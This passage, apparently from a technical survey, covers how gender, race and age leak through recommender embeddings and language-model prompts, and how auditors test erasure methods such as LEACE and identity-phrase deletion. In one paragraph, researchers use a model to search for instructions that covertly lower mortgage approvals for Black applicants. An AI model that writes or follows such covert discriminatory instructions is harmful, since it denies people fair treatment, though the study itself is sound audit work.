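Adversarial training removed most of the signal but usually left some. The ranges for Escobedo and colleagues cover two versions of their method, and the results on MovieLens varied by more than five points between test runs. Adjusting the finished embeddings left the classifier performing close to chance, at least for the kinds of classifier that Chen and colleagues tried.

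Age and country leaked as well as gender. Chen and colleagues' classifier scored 61% for three age groups (guessing scores 33%) on the matrix factorization model for MovieLens 1M. For eight countries (guessing scores 12.5%), it scored 43% on Last.fm. Removing one attribute did little to hide another. When Escobedo and colleagues trained only against age on MovieLens, gender could still be predicted with a score of 69.3%. Operators therefore have to target each attribute they want to protect.

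*LEGO* (2025) notes that even retraining from scratch can't remove an attribute that was never in the training data, because the model learns it from behavior. The attribute is also easy to extract. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites earlier work that inferred users' gender from their ratings after only a small number of users had disclosed theirs.

Recommenders based on language models have the same weakness. In *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026), a classifier predicted users' gender from the internal representations of such models. Its AUC, the probability that it correctly ranks two randomly chosen users, one from each group, was 4 to 30 percentage points above chance in the comparison systems. With the paper's own method, which projects the attribute out of the representation, the AUC was 0.9 points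 above chance.

### From leakage to unequal output

A model's output may not depend on gender even when an embedding reveals it, since later layers may not use the information. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (2026) reports cases of this on MovieLens. Classifiers could no longer infer gender or age from the recommendations, but could still partly infer them from the underlying representations, with an AUC of about 0.6. But on other datasets, and by one of the paper's two measures, no model's recommendations came close to hiding the attribute.

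*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports that a classifier inferred gender from lists of recommended films with up to 76.4% accuracy on MovieLens 1M. About 72% of the users in that dataset are men, so always predicting "male" would be nearly as accurate. The balanced figures in the table above are stronger evidence, but they concern embeddings rather than what users see.

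*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) measured demographic skew in which authors a language model recommends to readers. Once the model had an author's text and platform data such as engagement, adding nine survey attributes about the author, including demographic ones, changed the selection comparatively little. When the model selected for engagement, platform data accounted for 58% of the skew and the text for 29%. The survey attributes were the smallest of the three sources for five of the six selection goals, so hiding them in such a system would leave most of the skew in place.

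A separate attribute input can still matter. In COFFEE, switching it had a large effect on the Games dataset. How much it contributes depends on the model's other inputs, and a model with a rich history of each person relies less on the attribute label.

### Preference or disparity

Much of the remaining signal may be real preference, which is the main argument for leaving it alone. If more women than men like films with complex characters, an embedding that captures this taste also contains information about gender, and removing that information makes the output less personalized. Wang and colleagues equalized only quality for this reason.

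How much personalization suffers depends on the system. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on several attributes, adversarial training reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by an average of 6%, and adjusting the finished embeddings reduced it by 2%. Escobedo and colleagues lost between 2% and 3% when they removed gender with the simpler version of their method. These losses are modest, but averages can hide larger losses for some users, most likely those whose tastes are typical of their group, because the method has to blur the tastes that distinguish one group from the other.

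The text generators' scores fell further. When Wang and colleagues trained PETER with an adversary on the Games dataset, ROUGE-1 fell from 19.95 to 16.13, about 19%. This drop isn't directly comparable with a loss in ranking quality, and it may overstate the harm because ROUGE measures how closely the generated text matches the user's own review, even if that review was brief and uninformative. A user who writes a two-word review may still want to read a detailed explanation.

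The preference argument is therefore more convincing for a text's topic than for its feature coverage. A user's history is good evidence that they care about a film's script, but weaker evidence that they want to learn less about the film than other people do.

In the insurance example, an actuary can look at diabetes and native language and decide which should affect the price. The 300 numbers in an NRT user embedding aren't labeled this way, and a single direction may mix an interest in stories with a habit of writing briefly. This mixing also makes it hard to erase everything related to gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removed gender from representations of short biographies and race from those of another set of texts. Strong erasure often required neutralizing a large part of the representation. Beyond a certain point, further erasure hid little more of the attribute but made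 the representation much less useful for its original task.

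## Testing whether the attribute still influences the text

An auditor can follow six steps to test a generator whose attribute input is disabled. The early steps need only the model's outputs, while the last two also need its embeddings and activations (the vectors the model computes internally).

| Step | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the attribute input | The input is still connected | Proxy influence |
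| Measure the group gap | Average quality differs between groups | Individual effects that cancel out |
| Swap other inputs between matched users | Those inputs cause part of the difference | Inputs that nobody swapped |
| Predict the attribute from the text | The groups' texts differ in some way | Differences that this classifier misses |
| Probe embeddings and activations | The attribute is readable | Encodings that this probe misses |
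| Edit what the probe found | The model can use that information | Other copies of it |

The switch test is the comparison of next-word probabilities recommended above for masks. Once the probabilities match for every attribute value, repeating the test on thousands of users adds no information, because switching a disabled input cannot affect the output.

### Measuring the group gap

The group gap is an absolute value, so chance alone makes it positive. Suppose users' average feature coverage has a standard deviation of 3, and the test includes 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Even with no true difference, the measured gap would average about 0.11 features and exceed 0.26 in one test out of twenty. In a test of that size, the gap of 0.27 that remained for PETER on Movies would be barely distinguishable from chance.

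To find this baseline in real data, the auditor shuffles the gender labels among users several thousand times and recomputes the gap each time. If few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. To estimate an interval for the gap, the auditor repeatedly draws women and men with replacement from the test set and records the difference between their averages. The auditor should record whether each difference is positive or negative, because an interval for an absolute value can never extend below zero.

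The auditor should shuffle and resample whole users, since texts written for the same user resemble each other. The choice of unit can change the conclusion. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested an edit to a language model on 240 survey items from 12 pairs of demographic groups. The p-value was 0.0027 when every item counted separately and 0.019 when each pair counted once. The larger value was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

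A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be too large to accept, so the auditor should decide beforehand on the largest tolerable gap and check that the whole interval lies below it. The smaller that limit is, the more people the test needs. With the same standard deviation of 3, detecting a true gap of 0.1 features four times out of five takes about 14,000 women and 14,000 men.

### Swapping the other inputs

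The auditor can look for the source of a remaining gap by swapping inputs between groups. Suppose that, with the attribute disabled, texts for women average 4 features and texts for men average 6. The auditor regenerates the texts for the women's items using men's user embeddings. If the average rises to 5.5, the user embeddings account for 1.5 features of the gap and the items for the other 0.5. The split may differ if the auditor starts with the men's items, because the model is nonlinear.

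A narrower test is to match users before swapping their embeddings. The auditor pairs each woman with a man who has written a similar number of reviews, of similar length and about similar products. Any consistent change in quality after the swap comes from something the matching left out.

Matched swaps can reveal differences that the group gap does not show. In the earlier illustration with free user terms, disabling the attribute closed the group gap but left members of group A with 0.6 fewer features than members of group B whose past reviews were equally long. A swap between users matched on review length would reveal that difference.

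Matching users on a characteristic treats it as a legitimate reason for their texts to differ. If people who write short reviews still deserve detailed explanations, the auditor shouldn't match on review length. The auditor also needs a placebo test, because any two users' embeddings differ. Swapping embeddings between matched users of the same gender shows how much change in the text to expect from individual differences alone.

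An auditor can test a large language model by changing an identity cue in the prompt. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave six families of open models the same user history and changed only the identity statement, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". They scored the difference between the recommended lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Most of the average differences were between 0.40 and 0.98. Some of that difference may not be due to identity, since small changes in wording can also reorder a list. Measuring how much a neutral rewording of the prompt changes the list would provide a baseline.

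The auditor should also try several cues for the same attribute, because a model that ignores one may respond to another. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual assumption that names, dialects and other signals of group membership are interchangeable.

### Predicting the attribute from the text

A classifier trained to predict the user's gender from the generated text can detect differences that the chosen quality measures don't cover. The auditor trains it on texts for some users and tests it on texts for others. All users should receive texts about the same items, because otherwise the classifier may just learn which products men and women tend to review.

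If a classifier can predict the group from the text, the texts differ between groups, which may be acceptable. For example, explanations that discuss the script for Anna and the special effects for Ben would help the classifier even if both were equally informative. A second classifier that receives only the text's length and feature coverage can help distinguish differences in content from differences in how informative the texts are. If it does no better than guessing while the first classifier does well, the difference is mostly in content.

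A text classifier can score near chance even when the attribute still influences the text. If coverage follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 features in each group, a gap of 0.27 features between the group means gives an AUC of only about 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. The classifier therefore can't replace measuring the gap directly. The auditor should also run the classifier on texts generated with the attribute input switched on. If switching the input visibly changes the text but the classifier still scores near chance, it isn't sensitive enough.

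### Probing on held-out people

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute, such as gender, from an embedding or activation. It must be tested on different people from those it was trained on. If activations from the same person appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can recognize that person instead of learning about gender.

Even without such overlap, a probe with thousands of inputs can fit chance patterns. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained a linear probe to predict people's birth years from Llama 2 7B's activations. Its squared error was 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on held-out people, on a scale where always guessing the average year gives about 1.

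An auditor testing a language model should also run probes on prompts that never state the attribute. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that probes worked about as well when users only implied their gender, with phrases like "as a father", as when they stated it.

### Why a probe at chance can be guaranteed

Engineers sometimes edit embeddings to remove the attribute, then check the result with a probe. *LEACE* (2023) defines success exactly for linear probes. An embedding linearly guards an attribute if no linear predictor of the attribute can beat a constant guess under any convex measure of error. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every group has the same average embedding.

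A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average embedding. If women and men share the same average embedding, any linear predictor therefore has the same average output for both. With a convex error measure, replacing each group's predictions with their average never increases the expected error, so guessing that shared average for everyone does at least as well as the linear predictor.

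The LEACE method edits embeddings to meet this condition while changing them as little as possible. Let *μ* be the overall average embedding, Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and *δ* the difference between the two groups' averages. For two groups, and an invertible Σ, the edit simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction measures how far *x* lies toward one group, accounting for how the embedding's numbers vary together. It differs by exactly 1 between the group averages, so subtracting the fraction times *δ* from each *x* makes the averages equal.

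Two groups can have the same average embedding and still be distinguishable. Suppose one number in the embedding is −1 for half of the women, +1 for the other half, and 0 for every man. Both groups average 0, and a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess. But a nonlinear classifier can identify everyone's gender by checking whether the number is far from zero.

If the auditor fits the probe to the same data as the eraser, the best linear probe gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 regardless of the result with a different probe or new data. He, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". They applied LEACE to the outputs of four image models and tried to recover the erased attributes in three ways.

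| Classifier applied after LEACE | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, same data as the eraser | 0.500 |
| Linear, new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The figures come from image embeddings, so they may not carry over to user embeddings or a text generator's activations, but the proofs apply to vectors from any source.

### What remains among people with the same label

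He and colleagues also prove that erasing an attribute from the whole population can conflict with erasing it among comparable people. In their setting, an embedding should reveal a task label *W*, such as a taste for dramas, and hide an attribute *Z*, such as gender. The strength of the association between them is

$$b=P(W=1\mid Z=1)-P(W=1\mid Z=0)$$

If 70% of women and 30% of men prefer dramas, *b* is 0.4. Someone who knows only this preference can already guess gender better than chance. For a random woman and a random man, the probability that she prefers dramas and he doesn't is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In another 42% of pairs the preferences are the same, and half of those count as correct, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. The general formula is

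$$\text{AUC from the label alone}=\frac12+\frac{|b|}{2}$$

Suppose a linear score built from the embedding averages 5 points higher for people who prefer dramas, with no difference between women and men with the same taste. Women's overall average is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 points higher than men's. LEACE removes any such difference, so either the score stops separating people by taste, or it differs between women and men with the same taste. If the two tastes remain 5 points apart within each gender, women must score 2 points lower on average than men with the same taste.

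The same arithmetic gave members of group A 0.6 fewer features than comparable members of group B. A stronger, nonlinear eraser doesn't avoid the conflict, because when *b* isn't zero, any embedding that is fully independent of gender but still informative about taste must reveal something about gender once the taste is known.

He and colleagues therefore recommend a conditional test. The auditor computes the AUC separately among people with each label, then averages the results, weighting each by its number of woman-man pairs. An average of 0.5 means this classifier found no information about gender beyond what the label carries. The auditor should still check the separate results, because they can average to 0.5 even when some are above it and others below.

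An ordinary AUC above the label-only ceiling also shows that there is extra information, but an AUC below the ceiling doesn't rule it out. In the film example, a classifier that guesses gender from generated texts with an AUC of 0.68 is under the ceiling of 0.70, but it might be relying on something other than taste.

He and colleagues found such a case in 19,237 chest radiographs. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so *b* was 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, well above a noise limit of 0.578 derived from shuffled labels. A classifier that was not given the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.804, which is below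 the ceiling and would look harmless on its own.

Task-conditional LEACE equalizes the groups' average embeddings within each task label instead of overall. It removes up to two directions from the embedding and leaves the difference between groups that the label explains.

| AUC on chest radiographs | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
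| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Testing on all patients would wrongly favor ordinary LEACE. Ordinary and task-conditional LEACE leave about the same amount of information beyond the diagnosis, but the task-conditional version preserves much more of the intended task. Neither prevents nonlinear classifiers from detecting the attribute. The evidence is also limited for patients without a collapsed lung, because each test set included only 34 such patients with a tube.

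On CelebA, He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of labels. After LEACE, the conditional AUC averaged 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image model, and at least 91% of the original signal above chance remained. The task-conditional version helped mainly when the two labels were strongly associated. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage for the task was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

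An auditor testing a review generator has to choose which label to condition on. An auditor who conditions on a taste for dramas accepts that gender may be guessable from that taste. If the label is the length of past reviews, the auditor accepts that gender may be guessable from writing habits, which is harder to defend if longer reviews lead to better explanations.

### Editing what the probe found

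To test whether a model uses the information a probe can detect, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing that information from the model's internal representation and observing whether the model's behavior changes. It found that how well a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to whether the model used it.

For a review generator, the auditor could remove the gender direction from every user embedding, generate the texts again and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. Any removal damages the embedding somewhat, so the auditor should also test removing an equal number of random directions as a control. In two of three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removal affected the model's main task more than an older erasure method did. This never happened with LEACE or with a simpler method based on the difference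 between group averages.

If the edit has no effect, the probe may be at fault. Emneby and colleagues explain this with the weight that a linear probe gives to each independent direction of variation:

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² is the direction's variance, *n* is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a tiny chance covariance can give a large weight to a direction that hardly varies. The probe then points along directions the model barely uses.

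In the birth-year experiment, Emneby and colleagues copied one person's value along the probe's direction into another person's activations. When the probe was trained without the penalty, the edit brought the model's answers no closer to the copied person's decade, and the squared error stayed at 13.7. A suitable penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically for the edit. The researchers recommend choosing the penalty by how well the edit works, even if the probe becomes less accurate. Their theory covers numerical targets like birth year, but probes for gender usually predict a category.

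A small edit can also miss information that the model stores in several places. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) reversed the activity of units linked to race in three language models. This changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained.

### Readable but barely used

Robbani's study shows how large the gap can be between what can be read from a model's internal representations and what the model uses. Robbani tested whether Mistral 7B's internal representations of 169 demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, reflect how those groups answer Pew Research Center surveys. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their real answers and the distance between the model's representations of them. At the best locations in the model, the correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.63, even after correction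 for searching more than a thousand locations.

Yet the model made little use of this information. Replacing the whole identity stated in the prompt brought the predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, which is under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. The figure was 3.9% for a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. The measure counts only movement toward the real answers, so it could miss changes in other directions, which a fairness audit should also count.

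Robbani then copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, using only Mistral 7B. The effect was clearest for combinations of race and political ideology, where the internal distances matched the surveys relatively poorly. No effect survived correction for combinations of age and party, where the distances matched best. This insensitivity is a defect in a survey simulator but might be welcome in a review generator.

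In other models, the attribute information that a probe can detect does affect the text. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that gender information was concentrated in the middle layers of three language models. Replacing the activations in those layers changed the clinical case descriptions the models wrote.

A model can also keep recognizing an attribute after the attribute's biased effects have weakened. Shan and Mueller (2026) switched off selected internal features in Gemma 2 9B and reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making the model worse at recognizing names. So a probe that still detects the attribute after such a repair doesn't prove that the repair failed.

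Changes inside a model also poorly predict changes in its output. Lu and colleagues measured how much each identity cue shifted a model's activations and how much it shifted the recommendations, and found that the correlation between the two rarely exceeded 0.22. When they edited the activations to reduce their sensitivity to identity, the internal shift fell by a factor of up to eight, but the recommendations became more sensitive to identity in every condition they tested.

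### Equal decisions with race still readable

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. But the average difference between its internal representations of the two versions grew through almost all the layers before shrinking sharply in the last one.

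Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of this difference to the activations in the middle layers. Adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White names into denials. The opposite edit rarely turned denials for Black applicants into approvals. In Qwen2.5 14B, the edits worked best on applications with Black names instead, and in Llama 3.1 8B they made the output incoherent.

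These edits show that the model can turn the internal difference into a decision, but not that it does so in ordinary use, where the difference is a fortieth of that size and approval rates are equal. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. Those differences were also smaller to begin with, so a random vector of the same length as the racial difference would be a stricter control.

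In a test more relevant to an operator, they had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without openly asking for discrimination. The most effective instructions told the tested model to consider how the applicant came across, including the name. With them, it approved 37.6% of White applicants and 10.0% of otherwise identical Black applicants. Across four searches, the difference ranged from 1.8 to 27.6 percentage points. Equal outputs under one set of instructions therefore don't guarantee equal outputs under another, and an auditor should repeat the output tests whenever the operator changes the instructions or retrains the model.

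## Removing the attribute from a prompt when other cues reveal it

A general-purpose language model has no separate input for gender or race. When a user writes "I'm a woman", the word "woman" has the same embedding as in any other text, and the model may need it to answer a question about pregnancy. To disable the attribute, an operator therefore has to delete the identity phrase from the prompt or replace it with a neutral word such as "person".

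Deletion gives the same guarantee as masking if a woman's prompt and a man's prompt become identical without the phrase that states their gender. Real prompts usually differ in other ways, and the remaining text can correlate with gender just as a user embedding can. An operator can look for these cues by reading the prompt, but can hardly do this with a user embedding.

After removing the attribute, the operator needs to know whether the model can infer it from the remaining cues, whether those cues change the output, and whether such a change is unfair or simply fits the topic. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Robbani found with survey questions that a model can recognize an attribute and barely use it. A model may also give one group worse advice because of what its members tend to discuss, without inferring anything about them.

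### Deleting what the user states

Deletion is a sensible first step because it is easy and works with models whose weights the operator can't access. Stated identities also affect answers to questions where identity is irrelevant. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same factual questions to Llama 3.3 70B under 18 user identities, and its accuracy varied by up to 3.8%. A probe on the model's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with 86% to 87% accuracy, whatever the identity. The researchers conclude that a stated identity affects which answer the model gives but not the knowledge encoded in it.

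Identity-robust generation has three steps. First, a detection program marks phrases about education, religion, race, career, age or gender, and a language model judges whether removing each phrase would change the information needed for a correct answer. Next, a language model deletes the irrelevant phrases or replaces them with a word like "individual", and the system answers the edited question. If a phrase's relevance is unclear, the model keeps it. In an optional third step, the system adapts only the style of the answer to the user, for instance by using simpler words for a high school student. If a check finds that the meaning has changed, the user gets the unadapted answer.

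One test prompt began "I am a high school student" and then asked about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males. The method removed the first sentence but kept "Jewish", because the answer depends on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first two steps with three models and four benchmarks. The 18 identities included "unemployed", "Hindu" and "senior citizen". If $s_i$ is a model's score for identity *i* and $\bar s$ is its average over all identities, the disparity is

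$$\frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}\left|s_i-\bar s\right|$$

The table shows how this disparity changed when the method deleted identity phrases, and when the researchers kept the phrases but told the model to ignore them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Phrases deleted | Model told to ignore identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | −77% | −11% |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult general knowledge | −89% | −73% |
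| AmbigQA | Covering all readings of an ambiguous question | −73% | −10% |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −57% | +32% |

Both large reductions on MMLU-Pro depend heavily on one model, gpt-oss-20B. Deletion cut its disparity from 4.48 percentage points to 0.25, while the combined disparity of the other two models fell by 59%. Most of the original disparities were also small, with ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark below one percentage point.

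Since perfect deletion would make all 18 prompts identical, the experiment mainly measures how reliably the method finds and removes the phrases. Two of the researchers checked 500 edited questions and agreed with 98.8% of the edits. In one error, the method removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, which changed the question. In another, it kept "I am a full-time worker" before a question about Americans' working hours, probably because both were about work.

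After deletion, Llama 3.3 70B's score on each of the four benchmarks was within 0.3 points of its score on prompts that had never mentioned an identity. The method also worked with phrases from real users, such as "As a father" and "I was born in 1985".

The optional styling step did well in a narrower test that compared answers for high school students with answers for people with a PhD. Asking the model to adapt its style while answering increased disparity on two of three benchmarks. This step, which adapts the style of a finished answer, kept disparity low while still making the texts differ in reading difficulty.

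### Telling the model to ignore identity

Telling a model to ignore identity is even easier than adding a step to delete the identity words, but it leaves those words in the prompt, where the model can still attend to them. Zhang and colleagues told the models to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona". On StrongReject, this raised gpt-oss-20B's disparity from 0.83 to 1.41 points but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 0.41 to 0.28. An operator would have to test the instruction separately for each model and task.

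Recommendation systems show the same inconsistency. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, asked three small models to recommend jobs or news for "this user", then replaced those words with a pronoun or a role such as "a college student". They measured how much each list changed from the original and how unequal these changes were across groups. In job recommendations, one fairness instruction reduced this inequality by 74% for age in Llama 3.1 8B, but all three instructions increased it for gender in Gemma 2 9B. There, the difference between the most and least affected pronouns rose from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180, on a scale from 0 to 1.

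Some models also overcorrected, for example by recommending mainly news about women. One weakness of the measure is that it gives a good score even when every group's list changes completely. Rotar and colleagues found this for news recommendations by age, where the lists for all age groups had almost nothing in common with the original.

### What remains in one prompt

Suppose a user writes:

"I'm a 36-year-old woman. I've just come back from maternity leave, and on weekends I coach my daughter's netball team. I have six years of experience in public relations and a job offer in Chicago. What salary should I ask for?"

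| Phrase | Likely treatment | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "36-year-old woman" | Deleted | Nothing |
| "maternity leave" | Possibly kept, since a career break might affect pay | Gender, almost certainly |
| "my daughter's netball team" | Probably kept, since it names no identity | Parenthood, and probably gender |
| "six years of experience in public relations" | Kept | A hint of age and gender |
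| "a job offer in Chicago" | Kept | Little |

After the operator deletes the attribute, the model can still infer from "maternity" and "netball" that the user is a woman. To test whether this changes the answer, the operator could replace those words with "paternity" and "soccer" and compare the average salaries in the answers over many runs. If the original wording gets a lower figure, the difference is hard to defend, because the job and the experience are the same. If the user had instead asked how to explain a career break to an employer, the leave would be relevant and a different answer could be appropriate.

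A stricter edit would keep only the occupation, experience and city. This would remove the strongest cues without requiring anyone to list every word that might suggest gender. But the operator has to know which details the question requires, and a user who wanted advice on combining the job with childcare would no longer get it.

### What models infer from a conversation

Zhang and colleagues tested only identities that users stated outright, so their results may not apply to implied ones. Tonneau and colleagues report in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) that the estimated difference between groups can change direction depending on the cue.

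Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether stereotypes alone lead a model to assume a user's identity. They wrote conversations from templates in which the user asks for advice about six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations used neutral items such as bread, and others used items people associate with one group, such as miso soup or beer. A probe then predicted the user's group, or "no information", from the model's activations.

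For Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases after conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. But when the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

Indirect requests sometimes revealed an assumption. After one such conversation, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. The request called for a cultural topic, but Llama based its choice on a stereotype when it could have asked the user.

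These experiments also suggest that deletion risks replacing a correct attribute with a wrong guess. Stereotypes generally had less influence when users had stated their identity, though Llama's probe still assigned some of these users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. If an operator deletes "I'm a man" from the prompt of someone who designs clothes, the model may be more likely to treat him as a woman.

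Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how much cues to a user's race, gender or age change a model's recommendations. For each of nine kinds of cue, they wrote 50 pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with the cues and one without. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The templates put six stereotypes into one conversation, so the measured effects are closer to an upper limit than to what everyday use would produce.

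Between four and seven of the nine kinds of cue significantly changed the recommendations, depending on the model. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed them in all five models, while cues suggesting a White user changed them in none. One possible reason is that the models' default recommendations already resemble those they would give a White user.

Whether these changes are unfair is harder to settle. Someone who has been discussing Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model infers the user is Black, or because the films continue the conversation. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. They also point out that choosing suitable films for a child can protect the child. In their tests, telling the model to ignore demographics had little effect and sometimes moved the recommendations toward the stereotype. Removing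 the cue's direction from the activations usually worked better.

### Résumés without names

Employers have long removed names from applications to prevent discrimination, which makes résumés a good test of deletion. The remaining text can still reveal the applicant's group, as when a college's name suggests race. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 anonymous résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups, one for each combination of four ethnicities and two genders. This produced 4,100 résumés, including the originals.

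The tested models recovered ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the list of languages alone, but gender depended on a combination of weaker cues. Its gender score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with all four kinds of detail.

Hiring decisions by 18 models also differed between groups. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men ranked first most often, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian applicants tended to rank lowest. In direct comparisons with the original résumé, the best group's success rate was on average about 7 percentage points higher than the worst group's. The gap was similar for how often each group reached the top score for a job.

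Some of these details could be relevant to the job, since membership of a robotics club may suggest technical skill. But the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Tan and colleagues also compared résumés that differed only in the stated language. The version listing Chinese won most often in all four models they tested. None of the advertisements required a language, so that difference is difficult to justify as relevant to the job.

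An employer could respond by deleting the languages as well. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether this would be enough, using 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. All the résumés listed only English, but they differed in their descriptions of community work, activities and interests. Nine models had to identify the applicant as Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, or answer that they couldn't tell. Overall, they identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. The rate was 100% for every model when the cues were explicit, and ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when they were faintest.

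This recognition had little measurable effect on hiring. Any difference between minority and Anglo applicants that the models had in common was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. But the test had limited power to detect discrimination because the applicants met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted all of them. A difference might appear among borderline candidates.

Chen and Xiao also show how an audit can create the appearance of discrimination. When the models had to choose between two applicants, they appeared to select minority applicants at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. But the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. Once the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated the applicants as tied in at least 94% of comparisons. The same flaw can't explain the results from Singapore, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties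 and tested each pair in both orders.

Deleting a name after the model has used it can also leave cues to gender in the text. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then removed the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. A simple classifier using only word frequencies could still distinguish résumés generated with male names from those generated with female names.

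| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Random guessing gives 50% in both columns. Ethnicity here means German or Turkish names, and it leaked only weakly. The highest result was 56.6%, for a larger Qwen model.

The main cue for gender was the neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist"), which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann*, the masculine equivalent. The researchers had merged *Fachmann* with the feminine *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* separate, so the choice between the merged form and *Fachkraft* still revealed gender. Merging all three words would remove this cue, but Gemini also used *Profi* ("pro") more often for men, and other models may use different words for men and women.

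The job profiles contained no information about gender, so the name in the prompt was its only source. If the operator had removed the name before the model wrote the résumé, the résumé could not have leaked the person's gender. Leininger and colleagues did not test hiring decisions, and they caution that recovering gender from a text is not evidence of discrimination.

### Topics as proxies

Real conversations usually contain fewer stereotypes than templates or test résumés. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 conversations with chatbots by users who had reported their own demographics. To the end of each conversation, they added a question about salary, government benefits, a medical problem, the law or politics. The questions were the same for everyone, so any difference in a model's answers came from the earlier conversation.

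The users' attributes were hard to infer. When Kimi K2.6, a large model, guessed seven attributes from one set of conversations, it did better than always choosing the most common group for only two, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models did only slightly better than guessing.

The answers differed only slightly between groups. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the most distant groups received different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50. Salary recommendations varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

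The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to two users. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted these differences best.

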